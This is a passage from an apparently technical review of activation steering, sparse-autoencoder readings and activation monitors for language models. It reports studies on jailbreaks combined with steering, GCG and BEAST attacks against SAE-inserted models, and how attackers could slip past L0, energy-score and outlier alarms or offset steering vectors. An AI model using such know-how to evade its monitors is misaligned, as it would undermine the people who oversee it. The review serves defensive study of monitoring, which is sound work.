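The table shows the effect for the random directions from the earlier worked example, with 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions and every threshold set to one half. Fifty features are active at strength 1, and v is a unit vector with no special relation to any of them. The last column shows the effect if the model rescales the steered activation to its original length, as normalisation in many models roughly does.

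| α | Typical shift in an unrelated reading | Absent features reported as present | Reading of a genuine feature after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fewer than 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | about 3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.13 | about 90 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.25 | about 2,200 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.50 | about 10,800 | 0.22 |

Adding the steering vector v at strength α = 4 leaves unrelated features almost unaffected, but a feature whose probe has a dot product of −0.2 with v loses 0.8 of its reading, which is enough to hide it. At α = 16, the model detects thousands of false features. If it rescales the activation, genuine features fall below the threshold instead.

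The unsteered activation in this example has a length of about 7, so from α = 8 upwards v makes up most of the result. The later layers were trained on activations produced by text, few of which would look like this. *Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, and that later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from it. It assumes this decline rather than deriving it, but *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line produced behaviour far from the model's natural range, while following the curve of real activations moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next. If the days form a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the middle, where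 there are no days.

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used these shifts to measure side effects. When steering moves an activation from h to x, the damage is the average of (f · (x − h))² over all non-target features f. Nobody has a complete list of features, so the researchers estimate the damage from how activations vary in ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this estimate and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because raising α increases the estimated damage and lowers accuracy, whatever causes the drop in accuracy.

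In a more demanding test, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that minimises this damage with one that simply rotates the activation towards v by the shortest route. Both methods keep the activation's length fixed. Their average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points on any of four models, although the theory and the first result both suggest a larger gain. Keeping the length fixed may therefore account for most of the damage-minimising method's advantage over plain addition.

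### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the gap between the model's scores for each input's two possible answers as they raised the steering strength α from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets, the gap moved in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hid this.

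The answer format explained some of the variation. One vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and another when it was A, although the training data had balanced the letters. Balancing keeps the letters out of the average difference, but the model can still respond differently to the vector depending on which letter matches. The vectors' effectiveness depended mostly on the dataset, and the datasets that were easy to steer in one model were largely the same in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77).

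Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 datasets on the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and between 3 and 50 per cent in individual datasets. They counted even the smallest shifts, so the model would still have given the same answer for many of these inputs.

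Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector worked. The first was whether the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) for three-quarters of the examples and (−1, 0) for the rest. The average is (½, 0), which pushes the majority the right way but the minority the wrong way. The second was how cleanly v separated the activations for matching answers from those for non-matching ones. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also predict steerability across several model families, so a developer can spot some bad vectors before using them.

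*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) blames wrong-way steering on curvature instead. For a single input, the change in the gap between the two answers' scores is approximately

α(g · v) + ½α²(v · Hv),

where g is the slope of the gap and H describes how the slope changes. If g · v is 1 and v · Hv is −1, steering raises the gap by ½ at α = 1 but lowers it by 1½ at α = 3. The same vector can therefore help at one strength and backfire at another. This is compatible with the findings of Braun and colleagues, who mostly used α = 1.

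### Comparisons with prompting

A developer could often prompt the model for the behaviour instead of steering it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 target concepts. It combined eleven measures of side effects, including effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that steers activations produced more of the target concept than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

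The table gives some of their results for the 2B model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the question, and fluency. The researchers trained the methods in English and also tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in target concept (English) | Relevance lost: English | Relevance lost: other languages | Fluency lost: English | Fluency lost: other languages |
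|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| A-PSR, strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Difference-of-means vectors did badly even in English. In the other languages, their side effects more than doubled while their effect on the target hardly changed. A developer who checked only for the target behaviour would miss the increase in side effects. Steering with single SAE latents did even worse. On the 2B model, both methods that used them improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1, although the target concepts came from published labels of SAE latents, which should have favoured these methods.

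A-PSR achieved the largest gain in the table, probably because it learns a separate steering strength for each token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced the method, treats a prompt as a kind of steering and finds that its effect varies from token to token. Learning separate strengths brought steering closer to prompting, although prompting still did better on complex instructions.

Two other comparisons suggest where fixed vectors are most useful. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), activation steering could match or beat prompting when the target was a broad behaviour, but it fell well behind as the target became more specific. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering did at least as well as prompting at inducing personality traits but much worse at imitating public figures. Steering also produced much less coherent text, with an average coherence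 score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting.

### Prompts that counteract the vector

These comparisons leave out users who try to undo the developer's control. Steering seems to have an advantage against them, because they can write input that counters the developer's prompt but can't edit the model's activations. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which steering withstood attacks that broke prompt-based and fine-tuned safeguards.

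Steering can fail when a user changes the activation to which the vector is added. Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain reading of that activation exceeds 3, and steering adds 2 to the reading. If a request produces a reading of 2, steering raises it to 4 and the model refuses. If other features in the prompt lower the original reading to 0.5, steering raises it only to 2.5 and the model answers. Steering can also saturate. If the reading is already 5, the model refuses with or without steering, so the extra 2 has no visible effect.

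Steering also has less effect on longer activations. If steering adds a vector of length 2 to an activation of length 10 and the model then rescales the result, the vector supplies about a fifth of the new length, compared with about a fiftieth for an activation of length 100. Steering is therefore likely to do very little at tokens with massive activations.

The model's later computation can also counteract the vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE latents to push models off topic. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. They found 26 latents linked to this recovery, and switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 per cent. They point out that such resistance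 could protect a model from tampering but could also defeat a steering vector added for safety.

Tan and colleagues tested how steering vectors perform when the system prompt or user's message includes text for or against the target behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with ordinary prompts mostly stayed easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. As Braun notes, the vectors transferred best when the model already showed the target behaviour, which is when a developer needs them least.

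In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring steering directly under adversarial prompts. They chose one α for each vector on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed while they gave the model a role, reworded the template around the question, or encoded the text. On a hallucination test with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering by contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.59 to 0.78. That probability fell to 0.67 with the role prompts and 0.72 with the reworded template. Altered prompts don't always weaken the effect, though. On a refusal test with the 13B model, the role prompts raised the probability from 0.75 to 0.86.

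The encoded prompts brought nearly every score to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing between two answers. The models may have been unable to read the questions, in which case no vector could have helped. These chance-level scores also undermine the benchmark's robustness results, which depend on the ratio of the worst score under stress to the ordinary score. Of eight combinations of model and method on the refusal test, only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed. Its ordinary score was only 0.58, so a drop to 0.48 still left it with 83 per cent of the original.

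Ding and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging prompts, and there seems to be no published test that optimises prompts against a particular steering vector. The successful attacks on probes suggest that such prompts may exist, since text that lowers a reading along v would offset a push along v. It is unknown how far text could offset a strong push.

### Effects on refusals and other safeguards

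The best evidence that overlapping directions cause side effects comes from tests of refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as openness that had no explicit connection to refusal. Steering alone typically changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. Combining steering with simple jailbreak prompts raised that rate by up to 57 points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others.

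A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of its steering vector. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more. A vector's cosine similarity with a separately measured refusal direction predicted its effect much better, explaining 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest. Judging from the statistics, each model was tested with only about nine vectors, so these percentages could easily change with more data.

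Li, Fastowski and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the overlap. If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, then

v′ = v − (v · r)r

has a dot product of zero with r and should leave that reading alone. Removing this component consistently reduced the effect on refusals. That makes a causal role for the overlap much more likely than the correlation alone does. But the correction protects only the direction that the developer has measured, and refusal may involve several.

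*Steering Externalities* (2026) suggests that whether a model refuses may depend largely on the first few tokens of its response. A vector that favours compliant or structured openings could then prevent a refusal before it starts. This explanation is compatible with the previous one.

Steering affects other safeguards too. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how five steering methods changed behaviour in nine areas. Steering to reduce hallucination moved one model's political answers 25 per cent to the right and another's 28 per cent to the left. Reasoning was much more stable, with average changes below 2 per cent. The researchers suggest superposition as a cause but say their experiments can't establish it.

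Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activation is sufficiently similar to a chosen direction, usually reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them. In one case, steering Llama 3.1 8B to hallucinate less still left it partially jailbroken. The condition relies on reading the activation, so it can fail in the same ways as a probe. When the aim was to reduce bias, the condition triggered too often because the prompts resembled the ordinary ones used for calibration.

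### Steering without finding the feature

A vector can fail to change behaviour even though it reads a feature accurately, and it can change behaviour without corresponding to the feature in its name. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for the second case. For small α, steering changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the table of slopes linking the activation to those scores. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

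J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on behaviour. A probe that overlaps with v₀ would nevertheless give different readings for the two steered activations. The slopes depend on the prompt, however, so v₀ would have to satisfy the equation on every prompt to make the two vectors fully interchangeable.

They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about 123 degrees apart, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that hardly steer the model would also produce similar scores. Braun and colleagues provide better evidence, since their vectors for the same behaviour, built with different kinds of prompt, had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet all the kinds of prompt worked about equally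 well on average.

An SAE latent can respond to a concept and still be poor at steering a model toward it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model produce it. The first kind were relatively ineffective for steering, even when their labels matched the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour weren't the best for steering it.

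The geometry of the dictionary can help predict steering failures. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the number and closeness of a decoder direction's neighbours partly predict how large an α it needs. The strongest rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.55, and the prediction weakened in deeper layers. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry predicted only whether a latent could steer the model at all.

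SAE activations measured after steering don't show whether the vector worked. Adding a latent's decoder direction normally raises that latent's activation, because the encoder was trained to detect that direction. The latent would therefore appear active even if the added direction had no effect on the model's later layers.

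## What makes the readings harder to corrupt?

Some defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these cover only small changes, and nobody seems to have applied them to the SAEs of language models. Researchers have tested other defences on language models, but these mostly protect the model's answers rather than the tool's readings, and few of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence.

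### The encoder gap

A tiny perturbation can activate a latent that is barely inactive, so one remedy is to keep inactive latents far from activating. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, used this idea to prove a robustness guarantee for sparse coding, which finds the code z that minimizes the reconstruction error for an activation h plus an L1 penalty on z of strength λ.

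Let r = h − Dz be the part of h that the best code z leaves unexplained, and let dᵢ be the unit-length direction of dictionary entry i. At the best code, |dᵢ · r| equals λ for every active entry and is at most λ for every inactive one, so the difference λ − |dᵢ · r| measures how far an inactive entry is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ is the (s + 1)th smallest of these differences across all entries, for a chosen number s. If s is the number of active entries, τ is usually the difference for the inactive entry closest to becoming active. Choosing a larger s skips a few borderline entries and gives a wider gap.

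In the earlier sparse coding example, two directions had a dot product of 0.6 and only the first feature was on, at strength 1. With λ = 0.1, the best code is (0.9, 0), which leaves 0.1 of the first direction unexplained. The second direction's dot product with that remainder is 0.06, so the gap between λ and this value is 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04.

A perturbation smaller than the gap can't activate the second entry. The remainder r is the closest point to h in the region where every |dᵢ · r| is at most λ. Because that region is convex, moving h moves r by no more than the same distance. Each dᵢ has length 1, so no |dᵢ · r| can rise by more than the length of the perturbation. This guarantees only that no new entries become active, since active ones can still fade to zero.

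Sulam and colleagues require the gap to exceed twice the perturbation's length ν, which is stricter than this argument needs. They then show that the code can change by at most

ν / √(1 − η).

Here η measures how much the dictionary can shrink a sparse code, as in the restricted isometry condition. It is zero when the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and close to 1 when a small group of them can nearly cancel.

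The certificate for a linear classifier on the code follows. Suppose the winning class leads by a margin ρ, and the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors is c. The label can't change as long as

ν ≤ min(τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c).

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, because it covers every perturbation of the permitted length. On artificial data, a standard attack changed no labels within the certified distance.

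Widening the gap makes the code less accurate. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the gap to 0.12 but lowers the first feature's reading from 0.9 to 0.7. The certified distance can never exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3 for handwritten digits, so they could certify changes of at most 0.10 and 0.15 to images with a length of up to 1.

### Why the certificate doesn't carry over to text

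There seems to be no published version of this certificate for a language model's SAE. The proof needs the exact solution of the sparse-coding problem, which an SAE's encoder only approximates. However, a simpler calculation shows that an inactive JumpReLU latent with encoder row e, score u and threshold θ stays off under any change to the activation with norm below (θ − u)/‖e‖. But many scores lie close to the threshold, so some latent will usually have almost no margin.

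The dictionary is another obstacle. Nobody can compute η exactly for a large dictionary, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with the Babel function, which must stay below 1. For the 65,536 random directions in the earlier worked example, the Babel function reaches 1 before s reaches 20, but the SAEs for Gemma 3 have a target L0 of up to 150.

Edits to text also move activations much too far for the certificates to cover. David and colleagues found that typos rotated activations by 43 to 56 degrees. For an activation of length 1, a rotation of that size moves it by 0.73 to 0.94, several times the largest distance that Sulam and colleagues could certify. A useful certificate for text would also need a proven limit on how far any permitted edit can move the activation.

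*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offer certificates for language-model SAEs that put an upper limit on the model's average prediction error, using its error when it runs on SAE reconstructions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's limit for Gemma-2B is 13.6 bits per token, compared with about 18 for random guessing. These limits apply to text drawn at random from a fixed source, so they don't cover text chosen by an attacker.

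### Running the model on the reconstruction

An SAE normally reads a model's activations without changing them. A developer can instead replace the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so that an attacker can no longer influence later layers through the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. This doesn't remove false latents, though, and they would now affect the later layers too.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs into six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and attacked them with two automated methods, GCG and BEAST. The attacks were optimised with the SAE in place, so this was a test against an informed attacker. The median success rate fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent for GCG and from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent for BEAST. (One caption describes these as attacks transferred from the unmodified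 models, but the detailed results fit the informed attacker better.)

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | No attack, original | No attack, with SAE | GCG, original | GCG, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 14.2 |
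| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 |

With the SAE in place, GCG did no better than a plain request on the Llama and Mistral models. On Gemma 2 9B, it still raised the rate of harmful requests answered from 1.8 to 38.1 per cent. In five of the six models, the SAE also reduced the number of harmful requests answered without an attack. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model refusing more or writing less coherently.

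The BEAST result is weak evidence for the defence because the attack backfired even on the original models. They answered an average of 30.9 per cent of the requests with no attack and only 20.4 per cent under BEAST.

Sparser SAEs gave more protection. Saiyed and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on the unmodified Gemma 2 9B 77.3 per cent of the time and tried them on versions with different SAEs. The success rate rose from 0.9 per cent at an L0 of 11 to 14.4 per cent at 68 and 21.2 per cent at 310. The layer mattered even more, with 0.9 per cent of attacks succeeding when the SAE was at layer 5 and 51.4 per cent when it was at layer 35. The attacks were designed without taking the SAE into account, so these figures probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the SAE.

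It is also unclear whether the SAE removes successful attacks or only makes them harder to find. With an SAE in Llama 3.1 8B, successive steps of the GCG search became much more alike, and the search ended further from its goal. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the sparse code leaves an attacker fewer options. But a search that got stuck while successful attacks remained elsewhere would look the same. They tried a search three times as long, but report its effect on unmodified models and on transferred attacks, not on informed attacks against models with an SAE.

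The result also depends on which automatic classifier is used to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. On 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts, insertion lowered the average success rate from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent with one classifier, but only from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent with another.

Saiyed and colleagues did not test general ability, so estimates of the effect on ordinary users have to come from other work. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that insertion changed the prediction error by an average of 0.50 bits per token in Gemma-2B (about 8 per cent of the total) and 0.22 in GPT-2 Small (about 3 per cent). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that SAE reconstructions preserved most of two models' predictive ability, both on text like the SAEs' training data and on Wikipedia articles. An average over ordinary text can hide larger losses on rare subjects, which SAEs tend to represent badly.

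In the CLIP test by Stevinson and colleagues, inserting an SAE restored only 1 to 11 per cent accuracy on attacked images, even though the attacks weren't aimed at the SAE. Sparsity may partly explain why insertion helped less here than in language models. Saiyed and colleagues found that protection weakens as L0 (the number of active latents) rises, and SAEs for CLIP can have more active latents than the layer has dimensions. The difference may also arise because an altered picture only has to produce one wrong label, while a jailbreak has to produce a whole harmful answer. Varying L0 in CLIP would help to separate these explanations.

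### Alarms for abnormal activations

An alarm leaves the reading as it is and warns that it may be wrong. The obvious signals are reconstruction error for a TopK SAE and L0 for a ReLU or JumpReLU one. A developer can also measure how far an activation is from normal ones without using an SAE. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and Σ describes how ordinary activations vary. A deviation counts more in a direction where activations vary little, so an unusual mixture of features can stand out even if the activation has a normal length.

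These measures can flag different inputs. On text with typos, Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.09) between the Mahalanobis distance and their energy score, which combines reconstruction error with the activity of rare latents. Using both could catch more attacks, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured L0 on 2.24 million tokens each of English, computer code and random tokens.

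| Text | GPT-2 Small: mean (standard deviation) | GPT-2 Small: highest | Gemma-2B: mean (standard deviation) | Gemma-2B: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 (17.7) | 165 | 60.3 (16.5) | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 (19.3) | 203 | 64.3 (22.6) | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 (23.6) | 419 | 78.3 (93.7) | 3,840 |

The highest count of active latents for Gemma-2B is 23 per cent of a 16,384-latent dictionary. This is a clear exception to the moderate increases other researchers found with typos and shuffled words, and shows that real tokens can activate a large share of an SAE's latents.

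Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest raising an alarm when L0 exceeds 500. This alarm would never have gone off on the English or the code, but it would also have missed nearly all of the random tokens. Given the mean and standard deviation for Gemma-2B, at most 5 per cent of random tokens can exceed 500 in that model, and none did in GPT-2 Small.

A lower threshold causes false alarms. Suppose a developer sets it at 105, three standard deviations above the English mean for GPT-2 Small, and the counts follow a bell curve. It would flag 0.13 per cent of English tokens, 1 per cent of code tokens and 13 per cent of random tokens. If tokens were independent, an ordinary English prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger at least one false alarm 74 per cent of the time. The real counts have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the true rate could be higher.

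Averaging L0 over the prompt avoids these isolated alarms but makes the test very sensitive to the type of text. The average for 1,000 English tokens would typically vary by only about 0.6, so a threshold of 54 would pass nearly all English and flag nearly all code. A threshold of 70 would pass both and still catch a prompt made entirely of random tokens. But if an attacker raised L0 to 400 on ten tokens of a 1,000-token English prompt, the average would rise only to 55.5, which is lower than for ordinary code.

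Dense latents cause a different problem because many of them can come on together. Suppose the rare latents add 40 to L0 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and 100 dense latents are each active on a fifth of tokens. If the dense latents were independent, L0 would average 60, and a threshold three standard deviations above that would be 87. If 30 of them always come on together, perhaps at the start of a sentence, L0 averages 84 on those tokens. More than a third of those tokens then cross the threshold, so about 7 per cent of all tokens are falsely flagged. Raising the threshold to 105 would fix this, but an attacker could then add about 50 false latents to an ordinary token without crossing it.

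The energy score largely avoids the problem of dense latents, but harmless typos still raise it. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 772 for simple stories and 859 for the same stories with typos in 80 per cent of the words, and the two distributions overlapped. A strict detection threshold would therefore flag careless typists more often, while a looser one would miss many of the inputs it was designed to catch.

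Another possible alarm flags latents that never activated during calibration. It can work with TopK, which keeps L0 fixed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's figures imply that such latents appeared about 14 times as often on random tokens as on English in Gemma-2B, but only in about 9 per cent of cases. Checking how much the model's predictions change when it uses the reconstruction would have been misleading. The change was smaller on random tokens than on English because the model could only guess at random tokens, with or without the reconstruction.

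*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a small autoencoder on safety-related readings from several layers, using only safe inputs, and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. This can expose an unusual combination of readings across layers even when each one looks normal by itself. Since training requires no examples of attacks, the detector isn't limited to known ones. However, attacks designed to avoid the detector are harder to catch than unfamiliar ones, and Bailey and colleagues found that informed attackers could get past outlier detectors.

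Alarms based on crowding also can't be expected to notice a small group of well-chosen features, like the 18 in the earlier worked example.

### Training the SAE or the model

Adversarial training could make an SAE more robust. During training, the developer would search for the small change to each activation that most disrupts the SAE's code, then penalise the disruption. No one seems to have published a test of an SAE trained this way against an attacker who chooses the text.

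Such training would have to balance resistance to small changes against resistance to interference. For the two directions with a dot product of 0.6, a reading along the first moves by at most ε when the activation moves by ε, but it also includes 0.6 of the second feature. To remove this interference and still read the first feature at full strength, the weight vector must have length 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25, so the same change can move the reading by 1.25ε. At a dot product of 0.95, the change can move the reading by 3.2ε.

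More evidence supports training the model instead. Adversarial training made activations slightly easier for SAEs to reconstruct, although it is unclear whether it reduced interference. Suresh and colleagues used an SAE to guide the training of Llama 3.1 8B so that successful jailbreak prompts produced latents close to the average for unsuccessful ones. The jailbreak success rate on 1,988 new prompts from the same collection fell from 46 to 7 per cent. Accuracy on exam questions dropped by 0.09 per cent, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

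Nobody wrote new jailbreaks against the adjusted model, so its resistance to an informed attacker is untested. The method may also make the SAE a less reliable monitor. It trains the model to produce latents associated with refusal, so after training those latents are weaker evidence that a prompt is safe.

Suresh and colleagues used the same approach to help the model answer questions about error-filled speech transcripts. Accuracy rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent on these transcripts and from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent on the clean originals, so most of the gain seems to come from practice at the task rather than resistance to unusual input.

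### Noise, several dictionaries and slower decoding

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The standard result, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, applies when the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and at least a share p of noisy copies would get that label. No change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can then alter the label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. A share of 99 per cent therefore certifies a distance of 2.3σ. Like the encoder gap, this guarantee holds against informed attackers. On handwritten digits, Sulam and colleagues found that smoothing and the encoder gap certified similar shares of images. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many runs per input and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

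Smoothing the activation does not make a linear probe more robust. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the majority vote always agrees with the original probe, and the certified distance is just the probe's existing margin. Smoothing could help with a TopK code, where tiny changes can decide which latents are kept. Suppose two latents score 3.00 and 2.99, only one of them can be kept, and the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first is kept about 53 per cent of the time. If the scores swap, that falls to about 47 per cent, whereas without noise the latent would go from always being kept to never being kept.

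Smoothing can also delete or replace tokens. Most copies have to leave out an attacker's chosen token to stop it from deciding a majority vote. The defender doesn't know which token that is, so each copy would have to lose more than half of its tokens, and that much damage may produce abnormal readings even without an attack. Saiyed and colleagues cite a milder version that added noise to the token embeddings and cut GCG's success on the chatbot Vicuna from 94 per cent to zero. That test measured the model's answers, and there seems to be no comparable test of SAE readings.

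Comparing several dictionaries can reveal latents that exist only because of how one SAE was trained. The comparison is less useful against interference, which comes from the model's own directions. Two SAEs that both learned a feature's true direction and read along it will give the same false reading. Even if their overlaps with every other feature were independent, an attacker in the worked example would need only about 25 chosen features to corrupt both readings, instead of 18 to corrupt one.

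Suresh and colleagues found that the energy score was nearly the same for SAEs trained from different random starting points, although their individual latents differed. The score is therefore dependable, but adding a second SAE of the same kind would improve the alarm little. No published study seems to have tested a vote among dictionaries against an attacker who knew about all of them.

If the dictionary is good, solving the sparse-coding problem separately for each input removes some of the false latents that an SAE's encoder lets through. Each round of the basic method takes about as much computation as one pass through the SAE, so a hundred rounds take about a hundred times as much. Sulam and colleagues' certificate shows that the approach can withstand small changes to an image, but nobody seems to have tested it on a language model with text chosen to defeat it.

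## How much can a security control built on interpretability promise?

Nobody can yet promise that a monitor that reads a language model's activations will withstand every input. A deployer can state how often the monitor makes mistakes on traffic like its test data, and how much effort a particular team of attackers needed to get past it.

### From research tool to security control

A researcher who misreads an SAE latent can run another experiment, but a security control has to work against people who gain from its errors. Its owner therefore needs to know in advance whom the control is meant to stop and how often it fails.

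How much a security control built on interpretability can promise depends partly on the threat model, a statement of what attackers want, know and can change. Good results against members of the public, who see only a chatbot's replies, are little evidence that the control will stop attackers who have the model's weights.

Measuring the error rate requires correct labels, which are hard to get. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained and evaluated on labels from a language model judge, excluding any text the judge left unlabelled. If the excluded text is the ambiguous text, the measured error rate will be too low.

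The judge's mistakes also matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly labels one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful. In a random sample of traffic, about 100 of every 101 "harmful" labels would be wrong, and the probe's recall would mostly measure how often it repeated the judge's mistakes.

A control also needs testing by people who know how it works and try to beat it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks of the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its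 biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

The same kind of test would suit a probe. If a red team finds nothing, the control may be strong or the team may be weak, and comparing the team with several hundred paid outsiders helps to tell which. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a better attacker could find something. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the project, since it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate at the time.

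### One harmful request in 100,000

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent catches 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 1,670 hours to find those 90 requests.

The general rule is

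odds after an alarm = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate).

Here an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 90, which is strong evidence, but the odds started at about 1 in 100,000.

A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by another factor of 90 if its errors are independent of those of the first. The table compares several ways of combining two checks.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | True alarms per 1,000 false ones |
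|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Both must flag, errors independent | 81 | 1,000 | 81 |
| Both must flag, second check repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 30,000 | 2.7 |
| Either can flag, errors independent | 99 | 199,000 | 0.5 |

Requiring both checks to flag a request cuts the reviewer's work to about 18 hours but misses nine more attacks. Most of that reduction in work disappears if the second check repeats 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms, because a second flag then multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by only 3. That much repetition is plausible because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. A question from somebody testing their own company's network could easily cause a false alarm in both a probe and a language model that reads the text.

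Shared misses are similarly harmful when either check can raise the alarm. The second check catches nine of the ten attacks that the first misses if their errors are independent, but it might catch only two if they have mostly the same blind spots. Measuring the overlap on ordinary harmful requests isn't enough to tell which case applies, because two checks that miss different ordinary requests can still both miss an attack designed to evade them.

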